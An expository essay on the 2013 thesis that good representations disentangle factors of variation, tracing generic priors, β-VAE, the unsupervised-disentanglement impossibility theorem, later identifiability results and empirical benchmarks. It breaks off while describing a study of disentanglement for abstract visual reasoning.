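# Bengio's generic priors and the thesis that good representations disentangle factors of variation

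## What did Bengio, Courville and Vincent claim in 2013?

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that deals with how a program should re-describe its input before using it. A computer receives a digital photograph as a long list of pixel brightnesses. Most programs that do anything useful with photographs first turn that list into another set of numbers, called a representation. The choice of representation can make a problem easy or hard. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) illustrate this with arithmetic in the *Representation Learning* chapter of their textbook. Most people can divide 210 by 6, but if asked to divide CCX by VI, they would start by converting the numbers. The chapter describes a good representation as one that makes a later learning task easier.

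In *Representation Learning* (2013), Bengio, Courville and Vincent, computer scientists at the University of Montreal, argued that a good representation separates the underlying factors that explain the data, and that some very general assumptions about the world can help a learner find those factors. In the abstract, they present this as a hypothesis about why some representations work better than others. In the introduction, they make the stronger claim that an artificial intelligence must understand the world, and can do so only if it learns to identify and disentangle the factors behind what it senses.

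### Light, shape and material

The paper's example is an image, which results from light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces. Suppose someone takes many photographs of crockery on a kitchen table. Between photographs the lamp moves, a bowl replaces a mug, and steel replaces glazed clay. The lamp's position and the crockery's shape and material are *factors of variation*, underlying properties that differ between examples and help explain them.

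The camera records only pixels, and every pixel depends on the lamp, the shape and the material. Moving the lamp changes nearly every number in the file, although a person looking at the table would say that one thing had changed. The edge of a shadow can also look like the edge of an object. The information about all three factors is in the pixels, but it is *entangled*. A *disentangled representation* would have separate parts for the lamp, shape and material, so that moving the lamp changed only the lamp part.

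A "part" here can be one number or several. An object's position in space takes three coordinates, and Bengio and colleagues expected some factors to need a group of numbers that tend to change together. Teachers now often state the idea more strictly. In MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes that credits the 2013 paper, disentangled means that "different dimensions capture independent factors of variation", such as the identity of a handwritten digit and the thickness of its strokes. The 2013 paper is looser and does not formally define a factor.

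Bengio, Courville and Vincent call the general assumptions *generic priors*. A prior is an assumption a learner starts with before it sees the data. "Mugs have handles" would be a prior for one task. "The world contains several factors that mostly vary separately" is generic because it could help with photographs, speech or text.

### From hand-made features to learned ones

When the paper appeared, engineers still spent much of their effort designing representations by hand. A vision specialist would write code to extract image features that experience suggested were useful, then pass them to a fairly standard classifier. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that this made use of human ingenuity, but thought it also exposed a weakness in the learning algorithms, which could not organise the information in raw data on their own.

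Recent results were strong evidence that learned features can beat designed ones. A Microsoft speech system built on deep learning (networks that transform their input through many successive layers) cut the word error rate on one benchmark from 27.4% to 18.5%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a deep network had just cut the best error rate from 26.1% to 15.3%. These results are much weaker evidence that good representations disentangle factors of variation, because the ImageNet network learned from labelled photographs and nothing in its training required it to separate light from shape. *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) treated disentangling as one of the challenges still ahead for the field, along with larger models and better optimisation.

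### Smoothness, and why it runs out

The published paper lists ten generic priors, the last of which is missing from a preprint from October 2012. The list begins with *smoothness*, the assumption that similar inputs should usually get similar outputs: if $x \approx y$, then $f(x) \approx f(y)$, where $f$ is the function to be learned. Two photographs of the same mug that differ by a little sensor noise should both get the label "mug". Almost every learning method relies on this assumption. Some rely on little else, such as the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new photograph by looking up the most similar stored ones.

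Learning from resemblance alone becomes difficult when many factors interact. With ten lamp positions, ten shapes and ten materials, there are 1,000 combinations, many of which have quite different pixel values. A learner that relies only on resemblance needs an example close to each combination, so with ten such factors it would need ten billion examples. Bengio and colleagues describe this in terms of the "wrinkles" of the target function, meaning its ups and downs across the space of inputs. The number of wrinkles may grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors. This is a form of what statisticians call the curse of dimensionality.

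An extreme case is the parity function, which outputs 1 when a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so every string's nearest neighbours have the opposite answer. The number of examples a standard smoothness-based learner needs grows exponentially with the length of the string, even though the rule can be written in one line.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent still wanted to use smoothness, but on top of a learned representation. Pixel by pixel, a mug under a bright lamp may resemble a brightly lit bowl more than it resembles the same mug in the dark. If a representation has a separate part for shape, images that are close in that part are likely to share a label, so a simple smoothness-based method can predict it.

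### Multiple factors and the counting argument

The thesis depends mostly on the prior called *multiple explanatory factors*. Under this prior, different underlying factors generate the data, and most of what a learner finds out about one factor holds across many settings of the others. For example, someone who has seen handles only on white mugs by lamplight can still recognise a handle on a steel mug at noon. If the world works this way, the learner in the kitchen has something closer to 30 separate things to learn, ten for each factor, rather than 1,000 separate combinations.

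Bengio and colleagues connect this prior to *distributed representations*, codes in which many features can vary separately and each feature takes part in representing many inputs. They support it with a counting argument. Take 20 units and use them as a *one-hot* code, in which exactly one unit is on at a time. Clustering algorithms produce codes like this: they store 20 typical examples and assign each input to the closest. Such a code can distinguish 20 regions of the input space. Now let the 20 units be binary features that switch on and off separately. The number of possible patterns is

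$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

Twenty stored examples and twenty features take nearly the same number of parameters. If each input consists of 20 numbers, the examples take 400 parameters, and the features, which each compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, take 420. The gain comes from re-use. Each feature divides the whole input space in two, so it helps describe inputs that are far apart, whereas a clustering algorithm uses each stored example for only one neighbourhood.

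"Up to" matters in the claim that 20 features distinguish up to $2^{20}$ regions. Suppose an input consists of just two numbers, so that it is a point on a plane. Each feature of this simple kind then amounts to a straight line, with "on" to one side and "off" to the other. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. Each later line can cross every earlier one at most once, so the $n$-th line falls into at most $n$ segments, and each segment adds one region. Twenty lines therefore give at most

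$$1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 211$$

regions. Even three lines yield only seven of the eight conceivable patterns. The ceiling rises quickly with the number of inputs: it is 616,666 for ten inputs, and the full 1,048,576 becomes reachable at 20. Photographs have far more than 20 pixels, but if a particular set of photographs happened to lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet within the space of all images, the limit of 211 would apply to them again.

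A learner that can tell a million regions apart still has to learn the right answer in each. If the answers were arbitrary, it would need an example for every region. It can learn from fewer examples only when the answer depends on the features in some regular way, which is what the prior assumes. A distributed representation also doesn't have to be disentangled. Each of the 20 features could respond to a mixture of lamp position and shape, and together they would still distinguish the same number of regions.

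### The other eight priors

Under the *hierarchy* prior, abstract concepts can be defined in terms of less abstract ones. For example, edges make up a rim and a handle, these make up a mug, and mugs and bowls make up crockery. This prior is the paper's main reason for using deep networks, in which later features can re-use earlier ones. Each path through a network is a different way of re-using its parts, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For some families of functions, theorists have shown that a deep network can be exponentially more efficient than one that is too shallow.

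*Semi-supervised learning* here means the assumption that some of the factors that explain the inputs $X$ also explain much of the target $Y$. The term usually refers to a technique that relies on this assumption, in which a learner combines many unlabelled examples with a few labelled ones. Shape explains much of the variation among the kitchen photographs and also determines whether the label is "mug" or "bowl", so a learner that has picked up shape from unlabelled photographs should need few labels. The assumption would fail if, for example, the inputs were spread evenly over the whole space, because studying them alone would then reveal nothing about the labels.

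This prior has had mixed results in practice. In *unsupervised pretraining*, the usual method at the time, each layer of a network first learned from unlabelled data before the network was trained with labels. Goodfellow and colleagues later reported that deep networks do not need layer-by-layer pretraining, and that pretraining helps on some tasks and noticeably hurts on others. They cite a study of chemical activity prediction in which pretraining was slightly harmful on average but helped significantly on many tasks.

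*Shared factors across tasks* extends the same idea to several targets at once. Naming an object and planning how to grip it both depend on its shape, but the grip also depends on its material. A learner that represents these factors can use a different subset for each task. Bengio and colleagues cite two 2011 competitions in transfer learning (carrying knowledge from one task to another), both won by representation-learning methods. The wins show that learned features transfer, but the competitions did not test whether they transferred because they matched underlying factors.

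The *manifolds* prior is the assumption that real data lie near a *manifold*, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, and real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. If photographs differ only in the two angles of the lamp and the rotation of the mug, the million-pixel images lie on a three-dimensional surface. The paper gives some direct evidence from auto-encoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input by way of an intermediate representation. When researchers trained one to keep that representation as insensitive to the input as reconstruction allowed, the representation stayed sensitive to changes in only a few directions around each example. For handwritten digits these directions looked like small shifts and rotations, and for documents they looked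 like swapping one word for another on the same theme.

*Natural clustering* is the further assumption that different categories lie on separate manifolds. Small movements along the "mug" manifold still give mugs, but averaging a photograph of a mug with one of a bowl, pixel by pixel, usually gives an image that looks like neither and falls in a region where real photographs are rare. Bengio, Courville and Vincent found this consistent with the idea that people named categories because of such statistical structure, which brains discover and cultures pass on. That remark anticipates the natural abstraction hypothesis, the later claim that the world's structure leads many different learners to the same high-level concepts.

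The prior of *temporal and spatial coherence* is that observations close together in time or space usually share the same categories, or differ by a small move along the manifold. If a camera films the table while the lamp swings, the brightness of each pixel changes from frame to frame, but the mug remains a mug. A learner can use this prior by penalising changes in a feature, for example by the squared difference between its values at times $t$ and $t+1$. Bengio and colleagues suggest that penalising the absolute change instead would favour features that mostly stay exactly constant and occasionally jump. They also suggest that different factors may have their own time scales, which might help a learner tell them apart.

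*Sparsity* is the assumption that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation. The number of wheels is an important fact about a photograph of a lorry and irrelevant to one of a mug. One way to build this in is *sparse coding*, which represents an input $x$ by the list of numbers $h$ that minimises

$$\|x - Wh\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|.$$

The columns of $W$ form a learned dictionary of patterns. The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the input from those patterns, and the second penalizes every pattern used, so most entries of $h$ are zero. The paper also calls a representation sparse if most of its features do not respond to small changes in the input, even if they are not zero.

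The late addition to the list is *simplicity of factor dependencies*, the assumption that the factors in a good high-level representation relate to one another in simple, typically linear, ways. For example, with the sun at a fixed height, the length of an object's shadow on level ground is proportional to the object's height. This relation is trivial to state with numbers for height and shadow length, but very awkward to state in pixels. Practitioners make the same assumption whenever they put a linear classifier on top of a learned representation.

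The ten priors are about different things. Smoothness is about the function to be learned, manifolds are about the data, and shared factors are about how tasks are related. Bengio, Courville and Vincent presented the priors as examples, expected later work to refine and extend the list, and thought that successful methods would combine most of them. They did not show that all ten together are enough to identify the true factors.

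### Separating factors without discarding them

Researchers in pattern recognition had long pursued a related goal, *invariance*. An invariant feature does not respond to changes that are irrelevant to the task. To recognise a mug, for example, it helps if features stay the same wherever the lamp is. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, build in some invariance by *pooling*. They summarise a feature's values at several neighbouring positions, for instance by keeping only the largest, which discards the feature's exact position.

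Bengio and colleagues distinguish invariant representations, which discard information such as the lamp's position, from disentangled ones, which keep it separate from other factors. A classifier of crockery can then ignore the lamp's position, while a program that adds an artificial object to the scene can use it to draw the right shadow. They prefer disentangled representations because designers rarely know in advance which factors will matter, especially when one representation has to serve many tasks. In a video of people, one user may want to know who is present, another what they are doing, and a third how they are standing relative to the camera. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. If some information must be discarded, they would start with the directions in which the data vary least.

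Preserving information about the input is not sufficient, since raw pixels preserve all of it. It can also conflict with giving the representation convenient properties such as independence. Goodfellow and colleagues describe most representation learning as a trade-off between the two.

### What the authors left open

The largest gap, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, is the lack of a clear training objective for representations. A classifier can be trained to make fewer mistakes on the training examples, but a representation has no comparable error count because its value appears only later, when another program uses it. Bengio and colleagues ask how to translate "disentangle the underlying factors" into a criterion that a computer can optimise, and whether one is needed at all, since fitting a good probabilistic model to the data as closely as possible might be enough. They call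 the question "clearly open".

They also doubted that the best-known method for finding independent sources would do. *Independent component analysis* assumes that the observed data are a linear mixture of independent hidden variables, as when two microphones each pick up a different weighted sum of two voices, and it works backwards to the voices. The authors saw the resemblance to their own goal. But they thought it doubtful that a linear transformation could adequately relate truly independent factors to complex real-world data. This does not contradict their tenth prior, which expects simple relations among the high-level factors themselves and allows the route from factors to pixels to be as tangled as it likes. (Giving up linearity has a price, because independence alone then provably fails to identify the factors.)

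The kitchen table example shows why addition is too weak. A white glaze might reflect 80% of the light that falls on it and a dark one 10%. Doubling the lamp's strength from one unit to two then raises the brightness of the white mug by 0.8 and that of the dark mug by 0.1. Because light and material multiply, no fixed "more lamp" pattern added to both images gives the right result. Taking logarithms would make addition work in this example, but not for cast shadows or a mug that moves across the table.

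Most of the models that researchers then used to build invariant features reconstructed their input by adding patterns together, as sparse coding does with $Wh$. Bengio and colleagues observed that addition cannot combine a feature with a shift in position to produce the shifted feature, or a general "red" feature with a grey pattern to produce a red version of that pattern. They concluded that taking disentangling seriously would require models in which features interact in richer ways.

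## Can unlabelled data reveal the underlying factors?

The 2013 paper lacked a training objective for disentangling, and it called for models in which features interact in richer ways than addition. By the end of that year, *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) had introduced the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which later researchers used for both purposes. The VAE assumes that data arise in two steps. First, some hidden numbers $z$, the latent variables, take random values from a fixed distribution $p(z)$. Then those numbers produce the image $x$. The distribution $p(z)$ is also called the prior, but it covers only the latent variables, so it is narrower than a generic prior about the world.

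Training goes like this:

1. An *encoder* network takes a photograph $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent variable. These describe $q(z|x)$, a guess at the latent values behind the photograph.
2. The program picks a random $z$ from that guess, by adding noise of size $\sigma$ to $\mu$.
3. A *decoder* network turns $z$ into a distribution over images, $p(x|z)$.
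4. The training algorithm adjusts both networks to increase
$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first term is high when the decoder gives high probability to the original photograph. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. Kingma and Welling's example uses a prior in which every latent variable is an independent standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The penalty for one latent variable is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. If the encoder outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every photograph, the penalty is zero, but the variable carries no information. To carry information, $\mu$ or $\sigma$ must differ between photographs, which makes the penalty positive for at least some of them. For example, the penalty is about 3.8 when $\mu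 = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$.

Because the decoder is a neural network, it can model one latent variable scaling or shifting the pattern another produces, or one object casting a shadow on another, as well as patterns that simply add together.

### β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, made this into a disentangling method by inserting one number:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)), \qquad \beta > 1.$$

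Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind started from a constrained problem: reconstruct the images as well as possible while keeping the divergence below some limit. The multiplier $\beta$ sets how tight that limit is.

They had two reasons to expect a larger $\beta$ to separate the factors. A tight limit favours an efficient code, and if the lamp's position and the mug's height vary independently, giving each its own variable looks efficient. The prior also treats the latent variables as independent, so a stronger pull towards it should make the learned ones more independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, set out the two effects by splitting the penalty, averaged over the data:

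$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is how much information the latent variables carry about the image, and $q(z)$ is their distribution over the whole data set. Only the second part concerns independence.

On images of chairs, β-VAE put rotation, width and leg style into separate variables without labels, while an ordinary VAE mixed them. But $\beta$ was 5 for the chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities, and Higgins and colleagues had no way to compute the best value from the images alone. They suggest choosing it by looking at the output or by scoring the model against known factors, and both methods use some human knowledge of what the factors should be. They also point out that independent latent variables need not be disentangled.

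### Why independence is not enough

The main difficulty is that variables that mix the true factors can have the same distribution as the factors themselves. Suppose the true factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ are independent and $d \geq 2$. Locatello and colleagues proved that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same joint distribution as $z$, but every component of $f(z)$ changes when any single factor changes ($\partial f_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$, almost everywhere).

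Take the lamp's position $z_1$ and the mug's height $z_2$, measured so that both are independent standard Gaussians, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$y_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the squared distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change this distance, so $y_1^2 + y_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. But they are entangled, because each mixes $z_1$ and $z_2$ equally, and moving the lamp by one unit raises both by about 0.71.

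Suppose one decoder takes $z_1$ and $z_2$ and renders the photograph, while another takes $y_1$ and $y_2$, undoes the rotation, and then renders the photograph in the same way. Both produce the same photographs with the same frequencies, so a learner cannot determine from any number of photographs which pair of variables is the real one. Bengio, Courville and Vincent had left open whether fitting a good probabilistic model might be enough. This example shows that it is not, because the two models fit equally well.

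Increasing $\beta$ doesn't help distinguish the two codes either. Applying the same invertible transformation to two distributions doesn't change the divergence between them, and $f$ leaves the prior unchanged. If the encoder could output any distribution, the penalty would therefore be the same for the entangled code as for the disentangled one.

The proof also covers factors whose joint distribution, unlike a standard Gaussian, doesn't look the same from every angle. It replaces each factor by its percentile, which is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and converts the percentile to a standard Gaussian value. Then it rotates the Gaussian values and reverses the first two steps. Suppose both factors are evenly spread between 0 and 1 to begin with, and the rotation is 45 degrees. The point (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0), which rotation doesn't move, so it comes back as (0.5, 0.5). The point (0.84,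 0.5) becomes (1, 0), rotates to (0.71, 0.71) and comes back as (0.76, 0.76). Changing only the first factor has changed both new variables by the same amount, and they are still independent and evenly spread.

Specialists in independent component analysis (ICA) had known about this problem for twenty years. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources can be recovered up to order and scale. For example, two evenly spread sources fill a square, and rotating it gives a diamond whose two coordinates are no longer independent. But nonlinear mixing can also bend space, so it can turn the diamond back into a square. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that, for this sort of reason, nonlinear ICA has no unique solution. Locatello and colleagues credit them and describe their own addition as explicitly constructing completely entangled alternatives.

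### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that assuming independence is not enough to recover the factors from unlabelled data, but Bengio, Courville and Vincent never proposed relying on that assumption alone. In their tenth prior, they even assume that the factors are related, though only in simple ways. Locatello and colleagues limit their claim accordingly, writing that real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit, but that the bias must both select particular solutions and match the data.

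Adding assumptions about $p(z)$ is not enough, though. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) showed that a flexible model is unidentifiable with any fixed distribution over the latent variables, whether or not those variables are independent. Two priors from the 2013 list could be built into $p(z)$ this way: sparsity, with a distribution that peaks at zero for each factor, and simple dependencies, with a distribution in which the factors are linearly related. Neither will identify the factors if the decoder is unrestricted and the model learns only from single photographs.

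One solution is to restrict the networks, which β-VAE already does, perhaps by accident. Its encoder adds separate noise to each latent variable. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues suggested in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) that this restriction aligns the variables with the factors. Suppose the mug's height matters more for reconstruction than the lamp's position. An efficient encoder will record height precisely and the lamp's position roughly, so its uncertainty forms a narrow ellipse along one axis. In the rotated code the same ellipse would be slanted, which an encoder with separate noise for each variable cannot produce, so training favours the unrotated code.

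Burgess and colleagues tested the premise that factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. They gave a model the true factors of simple white shapes and gradually raised the limit on how much information it could encode. The model encoded position first, then size, then shape, then rotation. This supports the premise, but it isn't evidence that a model can find the factors, since this one was given them. And if two factors help equally, reconstruction can't distinguish them from rotated mixtures of the two.

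The other option is to observe more than isolated photographs. Several of the original priors suggest this approach, because they concern time, labels or several tasks.

### Knowing something else about each example

Suppose every photograph $x$ comes with a second observation $u$, such as the time it was taken, a class label or the previous frame. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) built a general framework on this idea, in which they train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of $x$ and $u$ from pairs in which $u$ is random. Khemakhem and colleagues brought the same assumption into the VAE by replacing the prior $p(z)$ with $p(z|u)$, and called the result the identifiable VAE (iVAE).

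The rotation example shows why this works. Say that in the evening the lamp's position has a variance of 4 while the mug's height still has a variance of 1. The covariance of the rotated variables is half the difference between the two variances:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_1, y_2) = \frac{4 - 1}{2} = 1.5.$$

So the rotated factors are no longer independent, and a learner that requires independence at each time of day can reject them. If only the averages shifted in the evening, both variances would stay at 1 and the covariance at 0. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this case is an exception, because the rotation cannot be detected when the factors are Gaussian and only their means depend on $u$.

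Their guarantee assumes that different factor values give different images (apart from noise) and that the factors are independent once $u$ is known. It also assumes that each factor's distribution belongs to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians, and that $u$ takes enough values with sufficiently different effects. For $n$ factors with $k$ adjustable parameters each, $u$ needs $nk + 1$ such values, or seven for three Gaussians whose means and variances both change. Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, unlimited data determine the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one.

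In a simulation with five sources and 40 time segments, iVAE's variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while an ordinary VAE and β-VAE failed to recover them. The published paper also claimed to prove that the result held for discrete observations, but the authors later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim.

### Pairs that differ in a few factors

In the section on disentangling, Bengio, Courville and Vincent make an observation about consecutive inputs that goes further than their prior of temporal coherence. Of the underlying factors, Bengio and colleagues write, "only a few at a time tend to change". Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, made a theorem out of a similar assumption. (Francesco Locatello was the first author of the impossibility result too.)

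Their learner sees photographs in pairs. Both photographs in a pair share some factors, and the other factors take new random values in the second photograph. Nobody tells the learner which factors changed. Suppose exactly one factor changes in each pair, either the lamp's position or the mug's height. Every pair then differs in only one of the true variables, but moving the lamp changes both rotated variables, $y_1$ and $y_2$, so in those variables the pair appears to share nothing. A model that used $y_1$ and $y_2$ as its factors, and changed one at a time, would generate pairs in which both the lamp's position and the mug's height changed. The learner can detect that these pairs differ from the ones it was shown.

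The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, with identical continuous distributions, and that the relation between factors and images is smooth and invertible. The number $k$ of factors that change within a pair must be fixed and known. For each factor, there must also be some chance that two pairs have only that factor fixed in both. For example, if only the lamp moves in one pair and only the shape changes in another, the material is the only factor fixed in both. Given unlimited data, any model of this kind that reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers each factor separately, up to order and rescaling.

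That last assumption is demanding, because two sets of unchanged factors can overlap in exactly one factor only if the sets are fairly small. With $d$ factors, at least $(d-1)/2$ must change each time. For ten factors, that means at least five, which is more than "a few". Comparing more than two pairs at once would presumably relax the requirement, but as it stands the theorem doesn't cover a film in which only one of ten factors changes.

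The authors warn that the assumptions may fail in practice, and use the proof mainly as a guide to designing algorithms. Their algorithm encodes both photographs and measures how much each latent variable differs between them. It treats variables whose difference is below a threshold as shared, and averages each one across the two photographs so that both have the same value. The threshold is halfway between the largest and smallest differences, so the algorithm doesn't need $k$ as an input.

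### Tasks that use a few factors

Labels for ordinary tasks can also help reveal the factors, even if nobody labels the factors themselves. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022), by Lachapelle and colleagues, combines two of the 2013 priors, sparsity and shared factors across tasks. Its method learns one representation for many tasks, with a linear predictor for each, and favours predictors that use few parts of the representation.

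Suppose one task depends only on the lamp's position and another only on the mug's height. Each predictor needs one input if it uses the true factors, but two if it uses the rotated variables. The predictions are equally accurate either way, so the learner rejects the rotation because it requires more inputs.

The proof extends this count to any invertible linear mixture of the factors. A mixture never needs fewer inputs on average than the factors themselves. If it needs no more, then the features a task doesn't need contain none of the factors it uses. For each feature to contain only one factor, the tasks must also be varied enough that, for each factor, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others. If every task that depends on the lamp also depends on the mug's height, and vice versa, sparsity gives no reason to separate the two. When the condition holds, the features match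 the factors up to order and scale. Sparsity helps much more here than it did as a statement about $p(z)$, because the tasks provide evidence about which factors can be used without the others.

### Results from 2026

Recent work has returned to the harder setting without pairs, labels or tasks. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two properties that earlier papers often treated as one. A model is *statistically* identifiable if repeated training runs produce the same representation, up to a simple transformation. It is *structurally* identifiable if that representation also matches the hidden variables behind the data, which agreement between runs does not guarantee.

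Their main theorem assumes a limit on how much the decoder stretches or squeezes distances. If the decoder preserves distances exactly, and the output of the whole network is itself identifiable, then the representations from two ideal training runs can differ only by rotations, reflections and shifts. If it distorts distances by a factor of up to $1 + L$ locally, any further disagreement is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$. This rules out the bending that makes nonlinear ICA hopeless. The remaining difference is mostly a rotation, which linear ICA can find if the variables are not Gaussian. Linear ICA still could not separate the lamp and the mug's height if both were Gaussian. On synthetic benchmarks, a plain autoencoder followed by linear ICA separated factors about as well as some of the best specialised methods.

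Nelson and colleagues need perfect reconstruction and a similar limit on distortion in the process that generated the data to show that runs which agree with each other have also found the true factors. Roughly, a step of a given size in a factor must change the image by about the same amount wherever it happens. The kitchen table example doesn't meet this condition very well, since doubling the lamp's strength brightened the white mug eight times as much as the dark one.

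Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, gives up the search for one set of variables that describes all the data, and asks which directions of change are independent around a single data point. If variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of separate terms, so its mixed second derivatives are zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p(s)}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

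The method looks for directions in which this holds at the chosen point, with a correction for the curvature of the space. The condition is necessary for independence but not sufficient. It also doesn't distinguish between directions when the second derivatives are equal along all of them, as with two standard Gaussians in flat space. Cunningham recovered the true sources in tests where the density and the geometry were known in advance, but much less is known about these for photographs.

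### Bengio's later priors

Bengio also moved away from assuming plain independence. The 2016 textbook chapter by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville adds *causal factors* to his list of priors, the assumption that the features in a representation stand for causes of the observed data. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), by Anirudh Goyal and Bengio, proposes that the high-level variables are causal and that changes in the world usually start with an intervention on one or a few of them. Locatello, Poole and colleagues cite papers by Bengio from 2017 and 2019 for the closely related idea behind their pairs.

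This is a fair reply to the impossibility theorem, which concerns learners that see only isolated examples from one unchanging distribution. It is also more realistic than assuming independence. If people in this kitchen drink tea in the evening and eat cereal in the morning, mugs will appear mostly under lamplight and bowls mostly in daylight. Shape and lighting are then correlated, and a method that assumes independent variables makes a false assumption. But someone can still switch on the lamp without changing a bowl's shape, and a learner that saw photographs from before and after would have evidence that shape and lighting are separate factors.

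The reply is a list of priors, though, so it comes with no guarantee. The theorem about pairs still assumes that the factors are independent, and they aren't in the example of the tea drinkers' kitchen, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

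## Do disentangling methods work, and do they help on later tasks?

Despite the impossibility theorem, a method can succeed if its inductive bias happens to suit the data, as β-VAE's separate noise for each latent variable might. By 2018 several groups had reported success, but the groups behind four leading methods had each also proposed a way to score such methods. Locatello and colleagues re-implemented six methods and compared them under the same conditions in the paper that contains the theorem.

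All six are variational autoencoders modified to encourage independent latent variables. β-VAE and AnnealedVAE limit how much information the variables carry, while FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE penalise statistical dependence between them more directly. The researchers trained each method at six regularisation strengths, which set how strongly it encourages independence, on seven image datasets, with 50 random seeds for every setting. The resulting 12,600 models all had the same network architecture and ten latent variables. The images were simple, such as white shapes on a black background or pictures of cars, and were labelled with their true factors.

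### Scoring the models

Locatello and colleagues used six metrics, of which the *mutual information gap* (MIG) is one of the easier to follow. For each true factor $v_k$, it finds the two latent variables that carry the most information about that factor, and takes the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};v_k) - I(z_{\text{second}};v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

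$K$ is the number of factors, and $H(v_k)$ is the information needed to specify factor $v_k$. Suppose the lamp on the kitchen table has four equally likely positions, so $H = 2$ bits. If one latent variable carries 1.8 bits about the lamp and the next most informative one carries 0.2, the gap is $1.6/2 = 0.8$. If the top two variables carry equal amounts, the gap is zero, even if together they give the lamp's position exactly.

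MIG is stricter than the 2013 idea of disentangling, which allowed a factor to occupy several variables. If a representation stores an object's angle as a sine and a cosine, in two variables that hold nothing else, its MIG score for angle can be close to zero. Five of the six metrics gave broadly similar rankings of the models, though how similar depended on the dataset.

### Luck mattered more than the method

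The choice of objective explained an average of only 37% of the variance in scores across datasets and metrics. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A poor setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one.

Users with unlabelled data can't recognise the lucky runs, because every metric requires the true factors. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably indicate disentanglement. Borrowing settings from another dataset helped only a little. Locatello and colleagues picked the best setting for one seed, dataset and metric, then compared a model trained with that setting on another seed against a randomly chosen model. The picked setting won or tied in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and metric stayed the same, 59.3% when only the dataset changed, and 54.9% when both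 changed, which is little better than chance.

The methods mostly achieved what their penalties directly target. Stronger regularisation made the randomly sampled latent values less correlated. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean $\mu$ as the representation, without the added noise, and the means generally became *more* correlated. The exception was one version of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlation between the means.

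### Learning from fewer examples

A common argument for disentangling is that later tasks should need fewer labelled examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, then divided the average accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the average accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

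This is weak evidence against the thesis. By the study's own account, its models seldom disentangled well, so we can learn little from it about what a properly disentangled representation would do. The ratio is also a crude measure. A representation that gives 30% accuracy with either number of examples gets a perfect 1, while one that improves from 80% to 100% with more examples gets 0.8.

In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that disentanglement helped on a harder task. Two of the four authors had also worked on the 12,000-model study. They generated puzzles like those in IQ tests, in which the last picture in a three-by-three grid is missing. Certain factors, such as shape or colour, stay constant along each row, and the solver has to work out which ones and choose the missing picture from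 six candidates. The team trained 360 encoders without labels, then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the resulting representations.

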